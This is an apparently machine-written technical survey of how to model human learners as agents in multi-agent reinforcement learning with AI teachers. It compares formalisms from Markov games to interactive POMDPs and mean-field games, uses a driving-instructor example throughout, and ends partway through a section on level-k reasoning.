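# Modelling humans as agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning with AI teachers

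## Background: reinforcement learning when one of the agents is a person

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program takes an action, its situation changes, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many steps, it learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Researchers call anything that observes a situation and chooses actions in it an agent, whether it is a program or a person. Multi-agent reinforcement learning applies the method to settings where several agents act in one environment and affect one another's results. Usually all of them are programs. If one is a person, such as a driver with a steering aid or a pupil with an automated tutor, the designer must also specify how that person acts, what they want and how they change with experience.

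### A single learner

The standard model of one learner is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the central objective as learning from noisy data a policy that comes close to maximising long-term reward, without direct access to an accurate description of the environment.

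Long-term reward needs a definition. The return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive late. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from there. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works out, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one that lies 17 steps away 0.84. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. The choice matters for teaching, because a lesson costs time today and pays off weeks later, and a low discount factor makes that payoff all but disappear.

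Q-learning is one of the oldest ways to find a good policy. The agent keeps a table of numbers $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, which brings a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The bracket is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and the value predicted in the table, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how much of that difference the agent adds to the entry. Murphy's example is a corridor of three cells, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\eta = 1$ and every entry starting at zero. Stepping down from the third cell ends the walk and gives a reward of 1, so after the first walk the entry for that step is 1. On the second walk the agent steps from the second cell down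 to the third. This step gives no reward, but the best action in the third cell is now worth 1, so the entry for the second cell becomes $0 + 1 \times [0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0] = 0.9$. On the third walk the entry for the first cell becomes $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, as the effect of the final reward spreads back one cell per walk.

The table provably converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof assumes that the transition rule doesn't change.

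### Several learners in one environment

A second learner breaks that assumption. The usual model for several agents is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, which Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, trace to Shapley in 1953 and Littman in 1994. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes it as the tuple

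$$(\mathcal{N},\ \mathcal{S},\ \{\mathcal{A}^i\},\ \mathcal{P},\ \{R^i\},\ \gamma)$$

with a set of agents $\mathcal{N}$, a shared set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}^i$ for each agent $i$, a transition rule $\mathcal{P}$ that depends on everybody's actions together, a reward function $R^i$ for each agent, and a discount factor. If all the reward functions are identical, the agents form a team. If two agents' rewards always sum to zero, they are opponents. Most dealings between people and machines lie somewhere between the two.

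From the point of view of a single agent, the others are part of what makes the next state more or less likely. Murphy writes agent $i$'s private transition rule as an average over what the others might do:

$$\mathcal{T}_i(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a^j \mid s)$$

Here $a^{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$, and $\pi_j$ for the policy of agent $j$. Suppose a pupil is learning to drive with an automated instructor, which stays silent as the car rolls towards a give-way line. In the first week the pupil brakes half the time, so silence leads to a stop with probability 0.5. By the fifth week the pupil brakes nine times in ten, so silence at the same line leads to a stop with probability 0.9. The road and the car have not changed, but what the instructor learned in week one about the value of staying silent is now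 wrong, a problem called non-stationarity. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that each agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process as long as the other agents hold their policies fixed, but no longer does once they learn.

Murphy notes that two agents who each improve their own policy by small steps may never settle, even in a one-shot game with two actions apiece. Many researchers nevertheless use independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment. Hughes and colleagues did so in a game where five players pick apples that grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. They gave the artificial players an added reward for good reputation. Like groups of real people, those players cooperated when they could tell one another apart and failed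 to when everyone was anonymous. Independent learners can therefore reproduce a pattern of human group behaviour, but this does not show that each player learns the way a person does. Hughes and colleagues also allow that motives other than reputation might fit the same data.

### Hidden information, best responses and self-play

The instructor in the car has another difficulty: it sees the pupil's hands and eyes and has no view of what the pupil knows. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes one agent that acts without seeing the whole state. The agent works from a belief, a probability distribution over what it cannot observe, and updates that belief by Bayes' rule. Suppose the instructor gives even odds that a new pupil has the habit of checking the mirror before a turn, and that pupils with the habit look on 90 per cent of turns, the others on 30 per cent.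 After one glance at the mirror the probability of the habit rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

and after a second glance to 0.9. The belief contains everything in the past that matters for choosing well. Computing the best policy from it exactly is out of reach for all but small problems, so practical systems approximate.

In a game, an agent's best policy depends on what the other agents do. A best response is the policy that earns the most reward when the other agents' policies are fixed. The agents are in a Nash equilibrium when each agent's policy is a best response to all the others. A game may have many Nash equilibria.

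In self-play, an agent trains with its own policy as its opponent or partner, so no human is needed. Programs trained this way have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. The method works much less well when the partner is a person, because the agent has learned the best response to itself and people play differently. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) reports that self-play agents performed drastically worse in cooperative tasks with humans than with copies of themselves, partly because they expected their partners to move optimally and people moved far more slowly.

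### Three places for a person

*SHARPIE* (2025), a software framework for experiments with people and learning agents, lists eight uses, in which a person may annotate rewards, demonstrate a task, take over the controls, work as a teammate or be the stakeholder whose preferences the machine must learn. The mathematics depends more on where the person's behaviour enters the model than on which of these roles they have. It can enter in three places, and the driving pupil can occupy any of them.

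The pupil can be modelled as a source of rewards outside the system. After each lesson the pupil gives a mark from one to five, and the instructor learns to earn high marks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Chen and colleagues count among the cornerstones of aligning large language models, works this way. It captures preferences that nobody could write as a formula, such as a dislike of a brusque voice. But such a model doesn't represent what causes the pupil to drive well or badly. An instructor that discreetly brakes at every junction may get top marks from a pupil who learns nothing. Replacing the pupil's marks with the result of a driving test gives a better target, but the instructor must still discover, by teaching real pupils, which lessons lead to a pass.

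The pupil can also be modelled as a fixed part of the environment. The designer records many learners, fits a program that predicts what a pupil does in each situation, and trains the instructor in a simulator against that program. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) follows this scheme with a pool of partners and draws one at random at the start of each episode, so the AI agent's environment is an average over the pool. The instructor can then prepare for timid pupils, rash pupils, and late braking in the rain. Because the pupils' policies never change, single-agent methods apply and keep their guarantees. However, a pupil in this model drives the same way in the twentieth lesson as in the first. A warning can therefore help only at the junction where the instructor gives it, and even the best instructor keeps intervening indefinitely.

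Designers can soften this by adding variables that describe the person and rules for how those variables change. *When not to help* (2025) treats a user's engagement as the hidden state of a POMDP. In its simulation of 100 decisions, the user chose correctly 91 per cent of the time when a policy timed the advice, 85 per cent with constant advice and 77 per cent with none. The simulated user follows the same equations that the policy planned with, so these results depend on the assumption that constant advice reduces engagement. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) likewise trains a coach in an environment that includes a learner whose skill level changes. A person modelled in this way can change only in ways that the designer foresaw.

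The remaining option is to model the person as a player with their own rewards, observations and way of learning. For example, a driving pupil may want to pass the test and get home soon, while the instructor's reward depends on how safely the pupil drives next year. The model can then produce a pupil who notices that the car brakes by itself and stops watching the junction, without the designer specifying that habit. It can also produce a pupil who hides a weakness to end the lesson early. But modelling the person as a player makes the learning problem harder. Each player's environment changes as the other learns, and several equilibria may exist. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) points out that people favour some equilibria over others and may change their own policy while the machine is adapting to them. The designer also has to guess the pupil's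 reward and way of learning, and if the guess is bad, the instructor will be trained for pupils who behave differently from real ones.

Even as a player, the person differs from the other agents in one respect. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) makes explicit that the person and the AI both shape the course of events, but the designer can optimise only the AI's policy. An algorithm that trains all agents together can adjust a model of the pupil, but not the pupil's own policy.

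### Guided and collaborative learning

In *Towards Computational Models for Reinforcement Learning in Human-AI teams*, Frattolillo, Brandizzi and colleagues (2023) sort research on human-AI teams by who does the learning. In guided learning, people instruct and machines learn. The person's feedback often serves as the reward function, but in other versions the person labels behaviour as good or bad, or names the right action. Frattolillo and colleagues describe these people as external to the multi-agent system. In collaborative learning, people and machines act side by side and both learn while working towards a shared objective. The main example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an assistance game in which at first only the person knows the reward. Frattolillo and colleagues found the theory well established and noted a gap in experiments with human participants outside language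 tasks.

The driving instructor fits neither scenario well. The machine teaches the person, which is the reverse of guided learning. In the Markov game that Frattolillo and colleagues adopt, all agents share one reward, so it cannot represent the conflict between a pupil who would like the car to do the work and an instructor that ought to refuse. The general definition can, because it gives each agent a separate reward $R^i$.

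Research on adaptation is also somewhat lopsided. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) counted eight works in which the AI adapts to the person, twelve in which the person adapts to the AI, and seven in which adaptation is mutual. It describes mutual adaptation as rare and recent, although seven is close to eight. A more serious gap is that almost no study measured whether mutual adaptation improves joint results over time. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses an earlier meta-analysis of experiments in which an AI advises people, which had found that such pairs do not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone. The re-analysis attributes this partly to experiments that give people little chance to learn. Explanations were associated with a gain for the pair when participants also received feedback,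 and with a loss when they did not. These are associations across studies, and the paper recommends experiments that directly vary the opportunity to learn. If it is right, many experimenters have unintentionally treated people as fixed processes.

### What makes an artificial agent a teacher

An AI teacher is an artificial agent whose objective is what a learner will later be able to do without it. An assistant's objective is how well the task goes while it is helping. If lessons end at time $T$, and $r$ is the reward for driving well, the two can be set side by side:

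$$J_{\text{assistant}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t<T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t^{\text{person}}, a_t^{\text{AI}})\Bigr], \qquad J_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t \ge T} \gamma^{t-T}\, r(s_t, a_t^{\text{person}}, \text{no help})\Bigr]$$

Suppose a driving instructor corrects every mistake. The car crosses all ten junctions properly during the lesson, but the pupil later manages only five out of ten alone. Another instructor lets harmless mistakes happen, and the car crosses only seven junctions properly during the lesson, but the pupil later manages nine alone. The first instructor scores higher on the assistant's objective, and the second scores higher on the teacher's. Wang and colleagues draw the same contrast between a copilot, which keeps the pair performing well now, and a coach, whose reward in their coaching game is the learner's independent performance.

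Behaviour alone does not always distinguish a teacher from an assistant. A teacher may take the wheel to prevent a crash or demonstrate a turn, and an assistant may hold back. The policy in *When not to help* withholds advice in familiar situations, but it is still an assistant by this definition because its score counts decisions made while the system is present. To check which one a system is, we have to measure what the person can do without it. We can't do this during the lesson, because once the instructor brakes at a junction, nobody sees how the pupil would have handled it. A teacher that has to decide at that moment must therefore estimate what the pupil would do alone, which requires a model of how this person acts and learns.

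## Formal models for groups of people and machines

In a Markov game, every agent sees the whole state. Several formalisms drop this assumption, which fails in settings such as a driving lesson, where the instructor cannot tell whether the pupil has noticed a cyclist and the pupil cannot tell when the instructor is about to brake. These formalisms differ in who observes what, whose reward counts and whether the person can change, so a designer who picks one makes assumptions about all three before training starts.

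### Separate observations

The partially observable stochastic game is the most general of these models. It gives each agent $i$ a set of possible observations $\Omega^i$ and a rule $O^i$ for how likely each observation is:

$$(\mathcal{N},\ \mathcal{S},\ \{\mathcal{A}^i\},\ \mathcal{P},\ \{R^i\},\ \{\Omega^i\},\ \{O^i\},\ \gamma)$$

At each step all agents act, the state changes, and each agent receives its own observation and reward. Because no agent sees the state, *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) defines a policy as a rule that maps the agent's own history of actions and observations to a probability for each action. Murphy adds that an agent's observations may or may not include what the others did. A designer has to decide which applies to the pupil. If the observations leave out the instructor's braking, the simulated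 pupil will attribute every smooth stop to their own braking.

As in the general Markov game, each agent has its own reward function, which is necessary for modelling the coaching game. The model also allows for learning, because a policy can depend on the whole history and the pupil may therefore act differently in the twentieth lesson than in the first. But the model does not describe how people learn, so the designer must get predictions about the players from another source.

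If all agents share one reward, the game is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Agents in assistance games also share a reward. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2004) gave an algorithm for the general game that finds an optimal solution when the payoffs are shared, but finding one can take extremely long. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compared problems with a fixed number of steps. For one agent that sees the state, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time. For one agent with partial observations, the exact algorithms take exponential time. For two agents who observe different things, the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP), so no polynomial-time algorithm exists and the worst cases most likely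 take doubly exponential time.

The double exponent comes from the number of possible plans. Suppose each agent has two actions and can receive two observations. A plan for three decisions must name an action for the first decision, for each of the two observations that may follow, and for each of the four possible sequences of two observations. That makes seven choices, so each agent has $2^7 = 128$ plans. For five decisions there are 31 choices and about 2.1 billion plans, and a solver has to match one agent's plans against the other's. A lone agent can compress its history into a belief about the state, but *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that this is not generally possible in a Dec-POMDP. The right action also depends on what the other agent has seen.

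The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses a puzzle with this property. Two agents each see a different position in a square grid, cannot talk, and must each name a tile for their position. They can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they agreed beforehand on a tiling of the whole grid in which all neighbours match. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, the environment picks the two positions in 40 steps, but the agents need a plan that covers over a million positions.

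This is a worst case, and many practical problems are easier. A bigger problem for teaching is that work on Dec-POMDPs assumes someone computes the joint solution centrally and then distributes it to the agents, as *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) points out. This suits two robots pushing a box, but an instructor who computes what a pupil should do cannot program the pupil to do it.

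### A separate description for people

Frattolillo and colleagues proposed a variant for mixed teams in 2023, the Human-AI Decision Process:

$$\langle \Theta_H,\ \Theta_A,\ T,\ R,\ O,\ \gamma,\ [C],\ [b] \rangle$$

$\Theta_H$ contains the number of people, their states, their actions and their observations, and $\Theta_A$ contains the same items for the machines. A designer can usually read a program's state and observations directly but can't read a person's, so Frattolillo and colleagues do not merge the two groups' observations into one joint function. The brackets mark optional parts that can supply some of this missing information. $C$ is a communication channel, which a pupil might use to report not having seen the cyclist. $b$ is a belief function, which the machine uses to estimate the pupil's state from behaviour.

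The separation is useful mainly because a designer must state which facts about the pupil the machine only infers. The process keeps the single team reward $R$ of their Markov game, so it has the same limitation for teaching. It also doesn't specify how people learn, and Frattolillo and colleagues give no algorithm for solving it.

### Folding the person into the environment

Because no algorithm can choose the pupil's policy, the designer can take it as given and solve only for the instructor's policy. This turns a two-player game into a single-agent problem.

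Begin with a partially observable stochastic game between an instructor $A$ and a pupil $H$. Write down the pupil's policy as $\pi_H(a^H \mid I)$, where $I$ is the pupil's internal state, meaning whatever the pupil has in mind that affects the next action. Add a rule $\beta(I' \mid I, a^H, o^H)$ for how the internal state changes after an action and an observation. Then treat $I$ as one more hidden part of the world, so that the state becomes the pair $(s, I)$. The pupil's actions and observations now drop out by averaging:

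$$\bar{T}(s', I', o^A \mid s, I, a^A) = \sum_{a^H,\, o^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid I)\; T(s' \mid s, a^A, a^H)\; O(o^A, o^H \mid s', a^A, a^H)\; \beta(I' \mid I, a^H, o^H)$$

The four factors are the chance that the pupil takes a certain action, that the traffic situation changes in a certain way as a result, that the two of them observe certain things, and that the pupil's internal state moves on accordingly. The instructor's reward becomes an average too:

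$$\bar{R}(s, I, a^A) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid I)\, R^A(s, a^A, a^H)$$

The instructor is the only remaining decision-maker, and it has a hidden state, observations and a single reward, so its problem is a POMDP. Solving the POMDP gives the instructor's best response to this pupil. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) takes this result from an earlier work by Oliehoek and Amato, *Best Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Multiagent Systems with State Uncertainty*.

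Suppose that $I$ records only whether the pupil has noticed the give-way sign. A pupil who has noticed it brakes with probability 0.9, a pupil who has not brakes with probability 0.2, and the instructor considers the two cases equally likely. If the instructor stays silent, the pupil brakes with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$. If a moment passes and the pupil has not braked, the probability that the pupil noticed the sign falls to $0.05/0.45 \approx 0.11$, and the instructor has good reason to speak.

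The difficulty of the POMDP depends on what $I$ contains. If the pupil reacts only to what everyone can see, $I$ is empty and the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) describes this version for human models fitted to data. If the designer has several candidate policies and doesn't know which is right, the policy is the hidden variable, as in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021). *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) includes the other agent's entire history of actions and observations in the state. This covers any policy, but with two actions and two observations there are over a million possible histories after ten steps, so a smaller summary of the other agent may be more practical.

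The assumed human policy also shapes what the machine does. *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent* (2021) treats the person as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often but not always. The person's goal is the only thing the machine cannot observe. The paper compares agents whose transition rules assume different human policies. One agent explicitly guides people towards the best target, and it plans as though they already knew which target that was.

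The pupil's behaviour can change even when the policy is fixed, because the rule $\beta$ can include learning or forgetting. The reduction fails when $\pi_H$ or $\beta$ itself changes. Suppose the designer records pupils driving with a silent instructor, and they brake at nine junctions in ten. The instructor's best response is to brake for them at the tenth. Real pupils discover that the car stops anyway and start leaving the braking to it. The instructor's model has no state for a pupil who relies on the car, so each missed stop counts as evidence that the pupil didn't notice the sign. The instructor then warns and brakes more often, which gives the pupil even more reason to rely on the car. The model couldn't have predicted this because it omits the pupil's own reward. The instructor's policy is now a best response to behaviour that pupils no longer show.

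### Learning the person's policy while responding to it

A machine has no data about a new pupil, even one whose behaviour never changes. A Bayes-adaptive model handles this by including the machine's uncertainty about the pupil in the state. In the simplest version, the machine counts outcomes. Suppose it starts with one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary refusal of its suggestions, then observes one real acceptance and three real refusals. It now estimates the chance of another acceptance as 2 in 6. Because the counts are part of the state, planning weighs the information a suggestion would provide about the pupil against the drawback of a refusal.

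Çelikok and colleagues built such a model for what they call centaurs, pairs of a person and a machine that act as one. At each step the machine proposes an action. The person sees the proposal and either lets it through or replaces it at a cost $c_h$, which stands for the effort of taking over. Each of them has a private model of the task, and the two may disagree about how the world works or how much the future matters. The simulated person is optimistic about the machine and assumes that it will agree with them from the next step on. They therefore override a proposal $a_m$ exactly when

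$$V_h - Q_h(a_m) > c_h$$

where $V_h$ is the value, in the person's own eyes, of doing what they think best, and $Q_h(a_m)$ is the value of accepting the proposal. With this rule the machine need not count every situation separately. It keeps a probability distribution over possible task models and costs, and discards those that do not fit the overrides it has seen. The doctoral thesis *Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for AI Assistants* (2023), which includes this work, explains why such structure matters. Data on any one person are scarce, so the set of candidate models must be rich enough to capture human behaviour and small enough to search with few observations. Which prior assumptions achieve this remains an open problem.

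In one simulation, a person asks to be driven to a vegan restaurant, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop that they cannot resist at close range. If the penalty for taking over the driving is 0.2 or less, the person always takes over and eats the doughnut. If it is 0.4 or more, the machine can drive straight past. For penalties between these values, the machine first tries the direct route and the person overrides it. It then learns to avoid the shop by taking a detour that is two steps longer, which the person accepts.

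In another simulation, the person believed that diagonal moves across a grid always failed, when they failed one time in ten. The machine worked out the person's model within about 10 of 100 steps, and then did better than both the person alone and a machine that ignored the person's views. When Çelikok and colleagues gave the machine the wrong model and the person the right one, the machine learned from the overrides to perform about as well as the person. All of these people are simulated and follow an override rule that the machine knows, so the results show that the inference works when the machine assumes the correct type of model for the person.

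Partial observability adds a difficulty, because a person and a machine can draw different conclusions from the same observation. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that has to pick up good rocks. The machine knows that the rover's sensor works well at a distance, but the person thinks it is nearly useless. After one distant reading, the machine is confident that a rock is good, but the person's belief has barely changed, so they veto the pick-up. Repeated readings would persuade them, but could take longer than driving to every rock. The machine can therefore make little use of its more accurate belief until the person's belief is close enough to it.

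The machine learns, but the person's way of discounting the future and their cost of taking over stay fixed. Çelikok and colleagues measured the return with the machine present, so their machine is an assistant, not a teacher.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The interactive POMDP of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi models the other agent as having beliefs that change. The hidden state includes both the physical state and a model of the other agent, including its beliefs. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 agents, and so on.

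Their example has two agents, two doors, a tiger behind one door and a prize behind the other. The prize is worth 10, meeting the tiger costs 100 and listening costs 1. A growl comes from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. If either agent opens a door, the tiger's position is redrawn at random, and a creak usually gives this away to the other. Ann and Ben, as we can call them, both start with no idea where the tiger is, and Ann knows this about Ben. Both listen. Ann hears a growl on the left and no creak, so she puts the probability of a tiger on the left at 0.85. This is her belief about the world. She did not hear what Ben heard, but she knows that his probability for the left is now either 0.85 or 0.15, depending on his growl. The chance that he also leans left is

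$$0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.745$$

which is her belief about his belief. She needs it because Ben will open a door only if he is fairly sure, and if he does, everything she has heard becomes worthless.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared this with a POMDP that treats Ben as constant noise in the environment, opening each door with probability 0.1 at every step. An interactive Ann who starts with no information about Ben's belief, then hears one growl and no creak, estimates the two probabilities at about 0.01 and 0.025 with two steps left. For plans of two and three steps, the interactive model gave a higher expected reward, partly because it tracks Ben's belief and partly because it accounts for how many steps he has left.

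The amount of computation grows with each level because Ann must solve the planning problem of each candidate version of Ben to predict him. If she considers ten candidates, she must solve about ten POMDPs. If each candidate Ben also considers ten versions of her, there are about a hundred, and a further level makes it a thousand. With $M$ candidates per level and $l$ levels, the number of POMDPs is on the order of $M^l$. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) reports that computation also grows exponentially with the number of agents, and that an earlier method could handle five agents without exploiting any special structure in the problem.

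A driving instructor who estimates whether the pupil has seen a cyclist is forming a belief about the pupil's belief. A pupil who slows down conspicuously to show the instructor that they have seen the cyclist is reasoning one level higher. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2019) uses nested beliefs of this kind for a learner that models its teacher.

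Two assumptions limit the model as an account of teaching. The standard belief update holds the other agent's abilities, senses and rewards constant, so the pupil can learn that the road is icy but not get better at braking on ice. The modelled agents above the noise level also choose only optimal actions, which real pupils rarely do. A third assumption, that an agent's actions can change another agent's beliefs only through what the other observes, is reasonable for lessons.

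### Whole populations

None of these methods scales to a million pupils and their tutoring programs. A mean-field game replaces the other agents with a distribution, and one representative agent responds to their average. In the basic version, every agent responds to the same average. A graphon mean-field game adds a table of weights, the graphon, that sets how strongly each type of agent influences every other type.

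Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2026), in *Parasitic Masquerade*, apply this to four groups: expert users, casual users, cooperative machines and extractive machines. Their weights describe four kinds of influence. People affect other people through peer learning and peer pressure. Machines affect people through recommendations. People affect machines through prompts and feedback, which are also the machines' only source of information about the environment. Machines affect other machines by sharing information. A person with knowledge $s$ between 0 and 1 chooses an effort $a$ to keep the following cost low over time:

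$$\tfrac{1}{2} a^2 e^{-\kappa s} + \gamma_h \bigl[s - (\mu^h + Z_{hh})\bigr]^2 + \gamma_{hm}\,(s - Z_{hm})^2 - \alpha s$$

The first term penalises effort, most heavily for people who know least. With $\kappa = 1$, the penalty for a complete expert is 37 per cent of the penalty for a complete beginner making the same effort. The second penalises distance from other people, where $\mu^h$ is the average of the person's own group and $Z_{hh}$ is the influence of others. The third penalises distance from the machines' influence $Z_{hm}$, and the last rewards knowledge.

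In the scenario that Hu-Bolz and Stovold call parasitic, casual users start at an average knowledge of 0.07 and end up clustered near 0.85. Their effort starts high and later drops to zero. People's uncertainty about the environment also falls further than in the healthy scenario. The pull of the machines drives this apparently successful learning, and the casual users end up with beliefs that come from the machines instead of from their own investigation. Casual users who begin near zero can stay there because the model penalizes effort so heavily, until enough random variation carries some of them past the barrier, while those who begin at 0.8 stay high.

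Hu-Bolz and Stovold produced the parasitic scenario by raising the machines' influence on casual users, weakening peer learning and adding noise, and they acknowledge that the extractive behaviour is built in through fixed parameters. The model uses no data from real people, so it shows that high average knowledge is compatible with dependence on machines, but not how common this is. To trace who influences whom, they delete the links between people and machines and solve the model again. This is close to testing pupils without their instructor, but because the machines are absent from the start, it can estimate only what people would have become without them, not what people can do after the machines leave. Because the model treats everyone within a group as interchangeable, it can inform policy for a school system but cannot choose the next exercise for one pupil.

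The table matches each formalism to the work it suits.

| Formalism | Who observes what | Whose reward counts | Can the person change? | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partially observable stochastic game | Each agent has its own observations | Each agent's own | Yes, but the designer must supply how | Stating a teaching problem in which pupil and teacher want different things |
| Decentralised POMDP | Each agent has its own observations | One shared reward | Only as the joint plan prescribes | Teams that can agree on a plan beforehand |
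| Human-AI Decision Process | People and machines have separate states and observations | One shared reward | No learning rule included | Listing what the machine must infer or ask about its human teammates |
| Single-agent POMDP with the person folded in | The machine sees behaviour; the person's internal state is hidden | The machine's | Only by a rule fixed in advance | Training or planning against a human model fitted to data |
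| Bayes-adaptive team model | The person sees each proposal; the machine sees each override | The machine's, with a model of the person's | Beliefs about the task can; preferences and costs cannot | Adapting quickly to a new person who keeps the final say |
| Interactive POMDP | Each agent has its own observations and infers the other's beliefs | The planning agent's, with a model of the other's | Beliefs can; abilities and rewards cannot | Short interactions between two agents where misunderstandings are costly |
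| Graphon mean-field game | People observe the environment; machines learn about it through people | Each group's own | Knowledge can, for a group as a whole | Studying dependence and tipping points in large populations |

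## Models of how people choose

An AI teacher needs the pupil's policy $\pi_H$ to plan for what the pupil will do. A choice model gives this policy for the pupil's current goals and knowledge, and a separate learning model describes how the pupil changes with practice. Some choice models derive the policy from a theory of what people want and how well they pursue it, while others fit it to records of what people did.

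### Boltzmann rationality

The most common theory assumes that people usually choose well and sometimes slip. Its inputs are the value $Q(s,a;\theta)$ of each action to somebody with goal $\theta$, and a rationality parameter $\beta$. Its output is a probability for each action:

$$\pi_H(a \mid s;\theta) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta)\bigr)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\bigl(\beta\, Q(s,a';\theta)\bigr)}$$

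Suppose a pupil reaches a give-way line on an empty road, where braking is worth 2 and rolling through is worth 1. With $\beta = 1$, the pupil brakes with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1) \approx 0.73$. With $\beta = 3$, the probability is $e^6/(e^6+e^3) \approx 0.95$. As $\beta$ approaches 0, all actions become equally likely, and as it grows without limit, the person takes only the best ones (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*). For a given $\beta$, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. If a cyclist is coming and rolling through is worth −3, the pupil with $\beta = 1$ brakes 99 per cent of the time.

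The formula has one free parameter and works for any task whose values the designer can compute. A machine can also use it in reverse to infer which goal would make the observed actions likely.

One known fault is that the model's predictions depend on how the designer lists the actions. If rolling through in second gear and rolling through in third count as two actions, each worth 1, the probability of braking drops from 0.73 to 0.58, although the pupil is the same. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this by merging actions with equivalent effects.

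More seriously, the formula wrongly treats every mistake as a random slip that becomes rarer as the stakes rise. A pupil who never learned to look over their shoulder fails to look every time, whether or not a cyclist is there.

The values themselves may also be wrong, because people care about more than the task. In the orchard game of Hughes and colleagues, most artificial players rewarded only for apples never learned to cooperate. The added reputation reward penalises a player mainly for contributing less than the others, and to a lesser degree for contributing much more. With this reward, the artificial players took turns cleaning the river, as groups of people did, though the game allowed other arrangements. Adjusting $\beta$ could not have fixed the earlier players, because their reward had no term for reputation.

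*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared an approximately Boltzmann-rational model with real behaviour. The data came from five people building houses over 18 sessions in a simplified version of Minecraft, a game of placing and breaking blocks. The model was a reinforcement learning agent with a bonus for acting randomly. It was scored by cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the action the person took. Lower is better, and the agent scored 12.23. A model that gave equal probability to each of the game's more than 20,000 possible actions would score about 9.9 (with natural logarithms). The agent did worse because it gave high probability to actions that people did not take. It also built much faster than people, completing 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, compared with their 25 per cent. The study tested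 only one approximation with one level of randomness, but fine-tuning $\beta$ is unlikely to close a gap of that size.

### Level-k reasoning

How a driver acts often depends on what they expect other drivers to do. Level-k reasoning represents this with a hierarchy of levels, much like the interactive POMDP. A level-0 player ignores the other player, and a player at any higher level chooses the best response to a player one level below. The model takes the payoffs, a rule for level-0 play and the person's level as inputs, and outputs an action.

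Take two drivers who approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. Each can yield or drive on. The payoffs to one of them, which Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, use for the game known as Chicken, are:

| | The other yields | The other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0 | −1 |
| Drive on | 1 | −10 |

- **Level 0** chooses at random, so this driver yields half the time.
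- **Level 1** expects a level-0 driver. Yielding earns $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times (-1) = -0.5$ on average, and driving on earns $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-10) = -4.5$. A level-1 driver yields.
- **Level 2** expects a level-1 driver, who yields. Driving on earns 1 and yielding earns 0, so a level-2 driver drives on.

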